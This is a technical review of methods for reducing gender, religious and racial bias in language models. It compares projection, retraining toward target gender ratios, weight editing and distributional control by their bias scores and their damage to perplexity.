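Both sums run over tokens that are among the most likely next words and also on a list of bias-sensitive words. q(v) measures how strongly the word v points along the bias direction. The correction is therefore strong where the model is likely to produce a loaded word and weak elsewhere, which partly answers the question of when to remove gender. The list is imperfect. Its female words included "sassy" and "seductress" but also "pregnant" and "midwife", for which a link to women is reasonable. When the team built the list from GPT-2's own embeddings, the most male words included "the" and "in", so they used GloVe instead.

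The results depended on the type of bias. For religion, the StereoSet stereotype score fell from 58.0 to 50.0 while the language modelling score stayed at about 88.5. For gender, the best stereotype score was 60.6, down from 62.7, and the language modelling score fell from 93.3 to 91.7. Human ratings of generated sentences about religion changed little. On a scale from 1 to 5, average fairness rose from 3.93 to 4.00, while the score for realistic content fell from 4.99 to 4.93. The gap in fairness ratings between religious groups shrank more, from 0.74 to 0.59.

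Those near-perfect ratings for content are hard to reconcile with some of the examples. One corrected sentence describes a Jewish person as an "ardent gardener who loved floral essences of fermented soy flavour and alcohol". Few people would write that, although it isn't a familiar stereotype.

The most important finding for language quality is that a classifier that detects bias better also uses more of the surrounding context, so projecting away everything it uses removes that context too. More rounds of projection made GPT-2 fairer by the team's measures but worse at predicting text. This happens because no collection of real sentences differs only in gender or religion. If sentences about women mention pregnancy more often and sentences about men mention football more often, a classifier can improve by detecting the topic, and projection then removes information about the topic. The problem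 was even clearer for religion, since nearly half of the team's 1,176 real-world examples contained the word "church". For gender, the team ran 80 rounds with three classes (male, female and neutral). Each round can remove up to three directions, so the procedure could remove up to 240 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

### What happened to perplexity

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, tested SentenceDebias and INLP alongside three other methods. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) trains the model further on text with swapped words, such as "she" for "he". Dropout also trains the model further, but with more of the network's connections randomly switched off. Self-Debias lowers the probability of words that become more likely when the model is prompted to produce biased text. The researchers applied the methods to GPT-2,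 BERT and two BERT variants, and measured bias with SEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

They also measured perplexity on part of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. BERT has no ordinary perplexity, so they used a version that hides each token in turn. BERT's scores therefore aren't comparable with GPT-2's. The results below are for models corrected for gender bias.

| Method | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-2 language modelling score | GPT-2 stereotype score | BERT pseudo-perplexity | BERT stereotype score |
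|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 91.0 | 62.7 | 4.47 | 60.3 |
| CDA | 35.3 | 90.4 | 64.0 | 4.10 | 59.6 |
| Dropout | 37.4 | 90.4 | 63.4 | 4.20 | 60.7 |
| INLP | 42.5 | 91.6 | 60.2 | 6.15 | 57.3 |
| Self-Debias | 31.9 | 89.1 | 60.8 | 5.49 | 59.3 |
| SentenceDebias | 65.5 | 87.4 | 56.1 | 4.48 | 59.4 |

SentenceDebias lowered GPT-2's stereotype score the most, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity, an average loss of 0.78 nats per token. That is over five times the loss from the smallest correction at the single pronoun position in the nurse example. The projection must have harmed GPT-2's predictions for ordinary text that has little to do with gender, because confining the damage to one token in 100 would require an implausible loss of 78 nats at each of those tokens. Meade and colleagues warn that it is unclear how much of the improvement is real, since a worse model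 can also score closer to 50.

In the row for INLP, GPT-2's perplexity rose by 41%, yet its language modelling score improved slightly, so this score can miss a large rise in perplexity. The team used only ten rounds of INLP on GPT-2, compared with 80 on BERT, because more rounds made GPT-2 unstable.

Perplexity fell in two cases, when the team applied CDA to BERT and when it applied Dropout to BERT. Meade and colleagues suspect the cause was the extra training on English Wikipedia, which resembles the test text. If so, the falls don't show that debiasing made BERT's language more natural. But the same extra training didn't lower GPT-2's perplexity, so the explanation is incomplete.

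Performance on a standard set of language-understanding tasks hardly changed. GPT-2's average went from 73.0 to 72.6 after SentenceDebias even though its perplexity doubled, so testing on these tasks alone would not have revealed the damage. The researchers suggest that the corrected models relearned what they needed when they were trained further on these tasks.

The bias results were inconsistent too. INLP cut BERT's average SEAT effect for gender from 0.620 to 0.204 but slightly raised the one for race. On CrowS-Pairs, SentenceDebias moved GPT-2's score for religion from 62.9 to 35.2, which is further from 50, although that test has only 105 religion examples. These figures come from small models released in 2018 and 2019, so they don't show how much projection would damage a large current model. They show that projection can lower a model's bias scores while badly damaging its language.

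### Spillover between kinds of bias

Most of these tests checked only the bias that the method targeted. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) also measured each method's effect on other biases. They applied four methods to each of ten models with one to seven billion parameters, from families including Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Each method targeted gender, race, religion and profession in turn, which made 160 runs. They scored every run on all four kinds of bias, for 640 evaluations.

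Two of the methods are projections, which subtract a bias direction from the model's hidden states. The one the team calls "logit steering" does this at the second-to-last layer and doesn't edit logits directly. "Activation patching" does it in each of the last five layers. The other two methods are prompting the model to avoid a bias, and BiasEdit, which changes some of the model's weights so that stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences become equally likely.

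The main measure was icat, StereoSet's combined score for bias and language modelling. It improved significantly on the targeted bias in 33 of 160 cases (20.6%), but worsened significantly on the other biases in about 151 of 480 (31.5%). Targeting profession lowered the score for profession by 3.16 points on average. Targeting race lowered the score for race by 1.70 points and the score for profession by 3.20.

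The methods differed widely in how often they lowered the stereotype score on their target, which Chand and colleagues counted as success:

| Method | Runs that lowered the targeted stereotype score |
|---|---|
| BiasEdit | 72.5% |
| Prompt | 45.0% |
| Activation patching | 42.5% |
| Logit steering | 35.0% |

Each method had 40 runs, and logit steering succeeded in 14 of its runs. An intervention that pushed scores up or down at random would succeed about half the time, and neither projection method beat that. BiasEdit did, but partly because the team trained it on StereoSet examples, which are the same kind of test. Its effects also varied the most between runs.

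The weak results for projection may be partly due to the team's setup. They computed each bias direction from the model's final layer, using short phrases such as "He is" and "She is", but subtracted it in earlier layers, where the direction for the same concept may differ somewhat. In the earlier SentenceDebias experiments, varied, natural sentences had worked better than simple ones. The study is therefore stronger evidence against this version of projection than against projection in general.

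Chand and colleagues explain the spillover by entanglement. In their view, models don't store gender, race and religion as separate concepts, because the training text constantly links them. Discussions of religion, for example, often involve gender roles and ethnic identity, so changing how a model represents one concept disturbs the others. The geometry of projection makes this plausible. If g is the gender direction and r the race direction, both of length 1, then removing g from a hidden state h changes its race component to

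(h − (h·g) g)·r = h·r − (h·g)(g·r)

Removing the gender direction g changes the race component by the gender component times g·r, the overlap between the gender and race directions. If the directions are perpendicular, g·r is zero and the race component stays the same. Otherwise, the change can be positive or negative, so we can expect side effects when the directions are entangled, but they won't necessarily be harmful.

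Some later studies found helpful spillovers. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026), a method that targeted only gender and race in BERT and two similar models also improved CrowS-Pairs scores for other categories, including religion, nationality and physical appearance. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.1 8B to counter gender bias also reduced other biases. Neither method is a projection, so these results don't contradict Chand and colleagues' finding that their own interventions often caused harm. But they are evidence against the stronger hypothesis that targeted corrections inevitably cause harm elsewhere, as is the fact that more than two thirds of the spillover evaluations showed no significant harm.

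The 20.6% figure counts improvements on the target and the 31.5% figure counts harm elsewhere, so comparing them doesn't show whether spillover is harmful on balance. That would also require the share of untargeted scores that improved significantly. The average changes are suggestive but not conclusive. The two declines in the profession score have p-values of about 0.03, but with 16 combinations of target and outcome, chance alone would produce about one result below 0.05 on average.

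Small samples are a particular problem for religion, the category most prone to both helpful and harmful spillover. The team used 976 StereoSet items on race and 827 on profession, but only 242 on gender and 78 on religion. A net switch of four religion items from the stereotype to the anti-stereotype would change the stereotype score by 5.1 points, while the same switch in race items would change the race score by 0.4. Chand and colleagues acknowledge that the small subsets may have amplified the swings, and gender, the second smallest, was also the second most volatile. Entanglement and small samples would both produce large swings for religion. Removing a random direction of the same size would help separate the two explanations, because any swings that still appeared would be unrelated to gender or race.

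StereoSet's stereotypes also reflect one culture and period, as the researchers note, and critics have found spelling mistakes and unclear examples in the dataset. The team's version of the language modelling score is lenient, since a model passes an item if it ranks either meaningful sentence above the irrelevant one. Even so, seven of the ten models scored lower on average after debiasing, and smaller models generally lost more. In one run, BiasEdit produced one of the largest reductions in stereotype score for a bias it wasn't targeting, but the language modelling score fell by more than 20%, so some of the reductions in untargeted bias may come from damage to the model. The test also can't show how generated text would read. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) criticises evaluations that compare probabilities because users see a model's responses, not the probabilities behind them.

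A given kind of bias may not have a single direction to remove. *Breaking Down Bias* examined this by pruning, which switches off parts of a model that contribute to biased answers. Pruning against racial bias in financial decisions worked poorly for commercial transactions. The researchers concluded that models represent racial bias only partly as a general concept and that the rest depends on context. If that also holds for hidden states, a single projection will miss some of the bias it targets while also removing information the model needs for ordinary language.

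## Retraining a model to match a chosen gender ratio

Retraining lets developers aim for a particular ratio of "she" to "he", whereas projection removes gender information without setting a ratio. Developers add a term to the loss, the number that training minimizes, and this term grows as the model's predictions move away from the ratio they want.

Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, trained recurrent neural networks, an older kind of language model, with a penalty on the gender component of their embeddings. Giving the penalty more weight reduced bias up to a point, after which perplexity rose and the model became unstable. Results were similar on three collections of text. Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, penalised the predictions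 instead, so that training pushed the probabilities of pairs such as "he" and "she" together. A simple version of this penalty is |ln(P(she)/P(he))|. In the nurse example it starts at 1.39 and falls to zero when the pronouns are equally likely. Applied at every position, such a penalty would also make them equally likely after "my sister said that", where nearly everyone would write "she".

### Two targets for 225 occupations

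Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, made the target gender ratio adjustable. They took 225 occupations from the 2024 US labour statistics. Women make up at most 30% of workers in 90 of these occupations, at least 70% in another 90, and between 45% and 55% in the remaining 45. They trained one version of each model toward equal shares of men and women and another toward the official figures.

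They built sentences from six templates, such as "my aunt works as a nurse" and "my aunt applied for the position of nurse", using 11 pairs of gendered words. For masked models, they hid the gendered word and measured its probability twice, once with the job visible and once with the job hidden too. Dividing the first probability by the second shows how strongly the job raises or lowers that word. They added up these ratios for the female words and for the male words, then scaled the two totals to sum to one. This gives the model's gender split q for each job, which they compared with the target split p:

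loss = ½ × Σ p(g) × ln( p(g) / q(g) )

The sum runs over the two genders, so the loss is half the KL divergence. Training minimises the average loss over all jobs. For example, 92% of dental assistants are women. A model that assigns 70% to women and 30% to men would have a loss of 0.073 against the labour statistics and 0.044 against equal shares.

Dividing by the probability with the job hidden corrects for models that write "he" more often in general, but it also changes what the targets mean. A perfect score for equality means that the job multiplies the probabilities of "she" and "he" by the same factor. By Bayes' rule, this is equivalent to "nurse" being equally likely given either pronoun. A model that writes "he" twice as often as "she" when the job is hidden can score perfectly and still write "he" twice as often for every job. In the same model, a perfect match to the figure for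 dental assistants would make the actual word probabilities about 85% female.

The researchers tested each model on 45 jobs and three templates left out of training. They also measured how well it predicted hidden words in ordinary text, using the average negative log probability of the correct word as the loss. The losses below are for GAP, a collection of texts with ambiguous gendered pronouns.

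| Model | Method | Target | Measured bias removed | Masked-word loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | AttenD | Equal shares | 98.9% | 0.477 → 10.8 |
| DistilBERT | KL loss | Equal shares | 99.6% | 0.477 → 0.515 |
| BERT-base | KL loss | Equal shares | 99.5% | 0.474 → 0.496 |
| BERT-large | KL loss | Equal shares | 99.4% | 0.983 → 1.125 |
| DistilBERT | KL loss | Labour statistics | 63.9% | 0.477 → 0.510 |
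| BERT-base | KL loss | Labour statistics | 64.9% | 0.474 → 0.505 |
| BERT-large | KL loss | Labour statistics | 60.6% | 0.983 → 1.129 |

AttenD, a rival method that Gaci and colleagues published in 2022, adjusts a model's attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each of the other tokens when it processes a given token. *Tackling Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues, 2023) describes AttenD's loss as the sum of two terms. One pushes the model to pay equal attention to different social groups, and the other keeps its attention weights close to those of the original model.

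On DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, AttenD removed almost all the measured bias but also almost all the model's ability to predict words. The corrected model's loss was 10.8, worse than the loss of about 10.3 (ln 30,500) from guessing evenly among the roughly 30,500 tokens in its vocabulary. Neither term in AttenD's training loss uses the model's word predictions, so a likely explanation is that training moved the hidden states away from what the output layer could use.

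The bias test can't detect this kind of failure. A model that ignored its input would give each gendered word the same probability whether or not the input included the job. It would get a perfect score, because every ratio would be 1 and every split exactly 50 to 50.

The damage didn't show up in scores on fine-tuned tasks either. AttenD's original paper reports that performance held up on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The harm SentenceDebias did to GPT-2 didn't show up on GLUE either, because models train further on each task. The comparison isn't quite fair to AttenD, because Shrestha and Srinivasan took the GLUE results from the original paper but trained AttenD on their own short template sentences. The original training data may have caused less harm.

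Their own method did far less damage. DistilBERT's loss rose from 0.477 to 0.515, which corresponds to a rise of about 4% in perplexity. BERT-large's perplexity rose by about 15%. Losses rose more on GAP than on ordinary Wikipedia text. For BERT-base trained toward equality, the increase was 0.022 on GAP and 0.011 on Wikipedia. We would expect this if the damage is concentrated in sentences about people.

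Labour statistics are a harder target than equality, because a model can reach equal shares by learning to disregard the job, but matching the statistics for a job it hasn't seen in training requires a rough estimate of the share of women in that job. Shrestha and Srinivasan also developed a more elaborate loss that stops the most lopsided group of jobs from dominating training, and combined it with a term that rewards correct predictions of hidden words. On BERT-large, this combination removed 64.6% of the bias, compared with 60.6% for the simple loss, but raised the masked-word loss to 1.256. On DistilBERT, it removed slightly less bias than the simple loss, with the same masked-word loss, though it did better on jobs dominated by women. The additions therefore seem to help little overall.

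For chat models, which don't fill in hidden words, the researchers measured the loss of each whole sentence and treated a lower loss as a stronger association. By this measure, Llama 3.1 8B was already balanced, with a divergence of 0.0008 from equal shares, but its divergence from the labour statistics was 0.118. Retraining cut the divergence from the labour statistics by 56.7%, while perplexity rose from 12.5 to 12.6 on Wikipedia text and from 25.6 to 26.7 on GAP. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B gave similar results, with a reduction of 53.8%.

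### Controlling what a model generates

In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) worked with generated text instead. They gave chat models 100 differently worded prompts about each of 39 British and American occupations and counted the answers. In the main experiment, the prompts asked only for the gender of a person in the occupation, such as a nurse.

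Their method adds a steering token for each gender, which the model produces before its response. It works in two steps:

1. The model computes probabilities for the steering tokens alone, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities.
2. The model writes a response that follows the chosen token.

The training loss has two parts, one for each step. The first is a KL term that pulls the probabilities of the steering tokens toward the target. The second is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a post-training method that learns from responses marked as desirable or undesirable. Jiang and colleagues prepared example responses in the target proportions, put the matching token in front of each, and marked them as desirable. They marked responses for the other gender as undesirable. This design may help keep the text natural, because the model chooses the gender once per response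 and doesn't need a separate correction at every pronoun.

The researchers measured error as the average gap between the observed and target share of each gender. The table averages their results over four Qwen and Llama models and both countries.

| Method | Error against labour statistics | Error against equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Stating the target in the prompt | 0.23 | 0.30 |
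| Ordinary fine-tuning on examples | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Steering tokens with the combined loss | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way of training chat models, raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Its error against an equal gender split was exactly 0.500 for every model. If a model answers "female" in a share p of its replies, the gap from an equal split is |p − 0.5| for both genders, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 only when p is 0 or 1. An average of 0.500 across all occupations therefore means the model gave the same gender every time for each occupation. Jiang and colleagues explain that methods like DPO push a model toward a single best response, which conflicts with matching a whole distribution.

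When the target ratio is lopsided, a model can lose all its variety and still get a moderate score. This makes the comparison with labour statistics misleading, because DPO looks no worse there than leaving the model alone. Women make up 21% of US software developers. One model produced "female" for software developers 8% of the time before DPO and never afterwards, but never producing it gives an error of only 0.21.

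The new method's advantage also depends on the target. When the target was equal shares, ordinary fine-tuning on balanced examples did just as well. The steering tokens helped mainly with the less regular labour figures.

Neither approach worked on longer text. When the prompts asked for a story about a day in the life of someone in the job, the average error against equal shares was 0.34 both without correction and with steering tokens. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's existing associations become harder to override as the text gets longer. Their training data may also have contributed, because every undesirable example pairs a token with text that matches it. The training therefore never directly penalises a story about a man that follows the female token. Steering worked better for the mood of stories than for gender.

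Scores on tests of general ability hardly changed, but the score on one of them, MMLU, could not have fallen much. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%, and the uncorrected Qwen 7B scored 26.9%. None of the tests compared the corrected text with human writing.

### Why one model looked both balanced and skewed

Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in both studies, was almost perfectly balanced when measured by sentence loss. But in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, its answers before correction were 0.34 away from equal shares for British jobs and 0.36 for American ones, or an average split of about 85 to 15.

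Random sampling doesn't explain the difference, because Jiang and colleagues also read the probabilities of "male" and "female" directly from the model before it generated anything, and these were already 0.30 and 0.26 away from equality. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) note more generally in *Bias in Language Models* that counting the next word over many trials eventually gives the same information as reading its probability.

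The way sentence loss is calculated may explain much of it, because developers usually average the loss over a sentence's tokens. If a model gives "my aunt is a nurse" four times the probability of "my uncle is a nurse", and each sentence has eight tokens, the total difference in loss is 1.39 nats, but the average difference is only 0.17 nats per token. The formula turns that into a split of 54 to 46, which has a divergence from equal shares of 0.002. Shrestha and Srinivasan interpret values in this range as no bias. The five chat models they measured, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, were also all about equally far from the labour statistics. Any models would be if the measure pushed their splits toward 50 to 50.

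If Shrestha and Srinivasan did average the loss, their retraining may have pushed the models much too far. For this measure to show a 70 to 30 split on an eight-token sentence, one version must be about 900 times as probable as the other. The retrained Llama's remaining divergence for jobs dominated by men is 0.069, roughly what a measured split of 70 to 30 would give against a true split of 92 to 8. Counting genders in text from the retrained model would show whether the retraining went too far, but they left open-ended generation to future work.

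The type of prompt also matters. Lum and colleagues compared artificial tests, such as asking who "he" refers to in an ambiguous sentence, with RUTEd (Realistic Use and Tangible Effects) evaluations. They had seven chat models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for English learners, and applied the same three measures of gender bias to the artificial and realistic tasks.

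Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter model was always the least biased on the artificial tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in two of nine comparisons, while chance would give three. Results also differed among the realistic tasks, so a good result for bedtime stories is a poor guide to language exercises. The study included too few models to rule out a modest relationship between artificial and realistic results, but its findings are a good reason to distrust a correction that researchers have tested only on template sentences.

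### Editing weights and matching predictions across groups

Some methods train a model to treat two versions of a sentence alike without specifying a numerical ratio. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, trained small editor networks that calculate changes to a few of a model's weights, mostly in its last layers. One term in the loss pushes the probabilities of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences from StereoSet together:

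KL(stereotype‖anti-stereotype) + KL(anti-stereotype‖stereotype)

Using both directions treats the two sentences symmetrically. A second term, the retention loss, keeps the probabilities for meaningless sentences, such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys", close to their original values.

BiasEdit lowered Llama 3 8B's gender stereotype score from 72.3 to 49.2, but the language modelling score also fell, from 95.8 to 82.4. Xu and colleagues say the method has "little to no impact" on language modelling, which is hard to accept given a drop of 13.4 points. The edited model did worse on this simple test than the uncorrected GPT-2, which scored 91.0 in the survey by Meade and colleagues. StereoSet's combined score, icat, would still rise from 53 to 81, because the improvement in the stereotype score outweighs the loss in language modelling.

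The retention loss helps. Without it, GPT-2 medium's language modelling score fell by 52 points to about 41, below the 50 that random guessing would give. But the loss protects only sentences that nobody would write, so adding ordinary text to it would be a more direct way to preserve ordinary language.

Another of their tests raises doubts about the score. They replaced key words in the test sentences, such as "soft", with synonyms from a dictionary database. Before any editing, Llama 3's gender stereotype score was 72.3 on the original sentences and 45.4 on the reworded ones, where 50 is ideal. Some of the synonyms may have been unnatural, but a score that depends this much on word choice is a weak basis for retraining a model. On the reworded sentences, BiasEdit moved Mistral 7B's score further from the ideal, from 48.2 to 58.2. The researchers didn't test generated text.

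HEIMAT, the method in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, doesn't need a collection of stereotyped sentences. It uses simple prompts to find out which groups a model associates with a situation, then builds sets of prompts that differ only in the group. Training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence between each prediction and the mean of all the predictions in the set:

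loss = (1/n) × Σ KL( p(i) ‖ mean of p(1) … p(n) )

If a model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.20 after a prompt about a woman and 0.04 after the same prompt about a man, the mean is 0.12, and training pulls both predictions toward it. This target comes from the model's own predictions and shifts as training proceeds. The loss is zero once "nurse" has the same probability after both prompts, so training does not require half of all nurses to be women.

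HEIMAT reduced the StereoSet stereotype score for gender from 60.3 to 52.7 on BERT and from 70.6 to 55.5 on Llama 2. BERT's average GLUE score only fell from 79.2 to 79.1, but the AttenD results show that a stable GLUE score proves little about word prediction, and HEIMAT's main results include no perplexity scores. In one worrying example, the original Llama 2 continued the opening "On Sunday, this Black man like" with a grammatical sentence about a police killing. The corrected model continued it with "has a serious accident and he is in a coma", which is ungrammatical and only slightly less negative. One example can't establish a pattern, but GLUE would miss this kind of damage.

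The paper also acknowledges that some associations are harmless, such as Christians being more likely than members of other religions to appear in churches. A loss that equalises predictions across religions penalises this association in the same way as a slur.

### Does correction have to damage the model?

In *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that debiasing need not make a model perform worse. They trace a model's gender bias partly to the embeddings of occupation words and partly to the later layers. In their view, earlier methods harmed models by changing the later layers, which also hold general knowledge. Their method, DAMP, adjusts only the embeddings of occupation words until "he" and "she" are equally likely, with a penalty for moving an embedding far from its original position.

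They compared it with other methods on four sizes of GPT-2. On the smallest, an equalising loss like that of Qian and colleagues raised perplexity from 25 to about 10⁴⁶, although guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give only 50,000. The average GLUE score fell only from 73.0 to 70.7. INLP, the repeated projection method, reached a perplexity of about 10¹⁶ in the same comparison, whereas Meade and colleagues had measured 42.5 for INLP on the same model. These failures are therefore probably due more to the setup than to the methods.

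DAMP raised perplexity only slightly on three of the four models, for example from 14.8 to 15.0 on the largest. But on GPT-2 medium, perplexity doubled from 18.5 to 36.9, and the stereotype score went from 53.7 to 46.3, as far below 50 as it had been above. Shared tokens may be part of the reason. In GPT-2, "jeweler" and "entertainer" end in the same token, so changing that token for one occupation affects the other and every other word that contains the token. GPT-2 also uses its embeddings to compute logits, so editing them changes the model's output directly.

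The theoretical argument is weaker than the title suggests. Liu and colleagues prove that the total bias can be written as the sum of the two parts, but this doesn't show that one part can be removed without making the model less accurate at predicting human writing. They also assume that the correct probability of "he" after an occupation is 0.5. But as the nurse example showed, if people write "she" more often and the model has learned this accurately, making the probabilities equal reduces its accuracy. Some loss is therefore inevitable when the target differs from human writing, but it doesn't have to be large, and DAMP's better results support that more modest conclusion. How small the loss can be for a given target is a separate mathematical question.

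### Equal shares or population figures

A developer using any of these methods still has to choose a target. According to Shrestha and Srinivasan, computer scientists usually call it bias whenever a model associates a job more strongly with men or with women, while psychologists consider the difference accurate if it reflects reality.

They argue that a model should match population figures because one that misrepresents the world will mislead people, which matters for fact-checking and health advice. Jiang and colleagues similarly mention medical diagnosis. This argument works best when someone asks about the figures themselves. A person who asks what share of dental assistants are women needs the answer 92%, but a model can give that answer and still write about male and female dental assistants equally often. In medicine, the useful fact is how disease risk differs between women and men,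 and training on the gender ratio of jobs doesn't supply it. Population figures also can't determine the gender of a particular nurse in a letter or medical record.

Equal shares can also mislead. A company that generated imaginary customers to plan a product for nurses would overestimate how many nurses are men. The case for equal shares is stronger for bedtime stories. Lum and colleagues worry that stereotyped stories may influence which jobs children think are open to them.

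The main objection to population figures is that they record past injustice. Kotek and colleagues raised it about chat models, and the researchers who built these methods largely accept it. Shrestha and Srinivasan write that real-world figures often reflect systemic inequalities and that developers should justify using them in each case. Jiang and colleagues warn that copying them can reinforce existing inequities. Both studies treat gender as binary, so neither study's target includes non-binary people.

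Population figures are also specific to a country. *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) uses official statistics from France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. English-language models serve British, American and many other users, so a developer who wants accuracy must first decide which country's labour market the model should match.

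Touileb and colleagues gave ten masked models two scores. The normative score is the percentage of occupations for which a model's gender split falls between 45% and 55%. The descriptive score is the percentage of occupations that the model correctly classifies as mostly female, mostly male or balanced, according to the country's statistics. Normative scores ranged from 0% to 19% and descriptive scores from 34% to 49%, so the models were closer to the population figures than to equality.

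The descriptive scores are less impressive than they look, because a model can match a third of a country's statistics without any information about its labour market. The large version of RoBERTa scored 34.6% on British jobs, but it was correct only on jobs dominated by women, as would happen if it treated every job as female. Both French models were correct only on jobs dominated by men.

Neither target describes how people write, and Ju and colleagues found in their counts that text follows the labour market only loosely. Training a model to match labour statistics may make it more factual in one respect, but there is no reason to expect its language to become more human.

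Shrestha and Srinivasan agree with Jiang and colleagues that the target should depend on the application. That is difficult for a general chat model, which uses the same weights to write bedtime stories and to plan products. Steering tokens might help, because a program could pick the token with odds that suit the task, without retraining the model for each target. This would work only if the text reliably followed the token, which it did in one-word answers about gender but not in stories.

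## Meeting a fairness target with the smallest change to the model

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, look for the smallest change to a model that makes it meet a given target, such as half of all biographies being about women. They measure the change by the new distribution's KL divergence from the original model.

### The closest distribution

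They treat a language model as a distribution over whole texts, in which a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The distribution they want has the form

p(x) ∝ a(x) × exp(λ × φ(x))

- x is a complete text, here a short biography.
- a(x) is the probability the original model gives that text.
- φ(x) is a feature of the text, here 1 if it is about a woman and 0 if not.
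- λ is a number that sets the strength of the correction.
- p(x) is the text's probability after the correction. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so a final rescaling makes all the probabilities add up to one.

With several targets, each has its own φ and λ, and the exponent is the sum of their products.

Khalifa and colleagues started from a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of its biographies were about women, so the odds were 0.074/0.926, or 0.08. Equal shares require odds of 1, which means multiplying by 12.5, and λ is the natural logarithm of 12.5, or 2.53. After rescaling, every biography of a woman is 6.8 times as probable as before, and every other biography is 0.54 times as probable. The divergence from the original is

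0.5 × ln(0.5/0.074) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.926) = 0.955 − 0.308 = 0.647 nats

per biography. No model that writes about women half the time can be closer to the original than this.

Any other distribution c that meets the target pays this minimum plus its own distance from p:

KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖a)

Suppose that 20% of the original model's biographies of women are about actresses, and that a cruder correction reaches equal shares but raises this figure to 60%. This adds 0.19 nats to the distance from the original model, for a total of 0.84.

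These divergences have the corrected model as their first argument. Calculating the increase in loss on human text requires the opposite order, though for a single yes-or-no feature the same p minimises both. If the original model matched human writing exactly, the correction would increase the loss by 0.43 nats per biography, which raises perplexity by about 1% for a 40-token biography.

But the original model didn't match human writing. Khalifa and colleagues cite a 2015 count in which women were the subject of about 19% of English Wikipedia's biographies, compared with 7.4% of the model's. Raising the model's share to 19% would therefore make it more like Wikipedia, and only raising it further would move the model away. The comparison is rough, because their program identifies women by the share of female pronouns and could miss some women in a short extract.

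### Training a model to follow the formula

For one yes-or-no feature, λ takes a line of arithmetic. For several overlapping features, Khalifa and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Sample 20,000 texts from the original model.
2. Give each text a weight of exp(λ × φ(x)).
3. Compute the weighted average of each feature, which estimates its share under p.
4. Adjust λ until these averages are close to the targets.

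The search stops when the squared gap falls below 0.01. With a single target, the gap can be almost ten percentage points, so a search that starts at λ = 0 could stop as soon as the share of women passes 40%.

The formula gives relative probabilities for finished texts, but a language model has to choose one token at a time. The exact correction to the next token v would be

p(v | text so far) ∝ a(v | text so far) × (1 + 11.5 × w(v))

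where w(v) is the chance, under the original model, that the biography turns out to be about a woman if v comes next. GPT-2 doesn't compute w(v), and finding it exactly would mean adding up every possible ending.

Khalifa and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to imitate p. They sample texts from the original model and train the copy to raise the probability of each text in proportion to its weight, so a biography of a woman counts 12.5 times as much as any other. When the copy gets closer to p than the model supplying the samples, they start sampling from the copy and adjust the weights to match. This speeds up training most when the desired texts are rare.

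The table shows two experiments, one with a target for women and one with four targets for professions.

| Feature | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 35.6% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.3% |
| Art | 40% | 10.0% | 31.6% |
| Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

Training raised the share of women to 35.6% (36.7% in the paper's own table), about two thirds of the way to equal shares. The smallest change that reaches 35.6% has a divergence of 0.33 nats from the original model, only half of what equal shares would require. On gender share alone, the trained model is about as far above Wikipedia's 19% as the original model was below it, at 0.07 nats in each case.

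Part of the shortfall may come from the loose stopping rule for λ. Khalifa and colleagues suspect a deeper difficulty with models that write one token at a time. In a separate test, they sampled a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of them. When the model best predicted the held-back texts, only 56% of its output contained the word. More training raised that figure, but the model began to memorise its examples. Memorising is unsurprising with so few examples, so the test doesn't establish a hard limit.

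They measured fluency and diversity in other experiments, where every text had to have a given property. Across 17 such tests, their method stayed closest to GPT-2 and produced the most diverse text overall. They compared it with reinforcement learning methods, which train a model to earn a high score. When the goal was very positive text, one of these methods wrote "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" 4,418 times in 10,000 samples, despite a penalty for diverging from the original model. In theory, the best solution under that penalty has the same exponential form, with λ determined by the developer's penalty setting, but in practice training got stuck on a few sentences.

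They also compared sentiment control with two other methods, PPLM and CTRL, using a separate GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of the results. For positive text, their method scored 13.5 and PPLM scored 29.3. CTRL scored 26.8 at its recommended settings, and its output was positive more often (78% against 56%). Lower perplexity means the output is more predictable to another model, so dull text also scores well, and 13.5 is hard to interpret without a figure for unmodified GPT-2.

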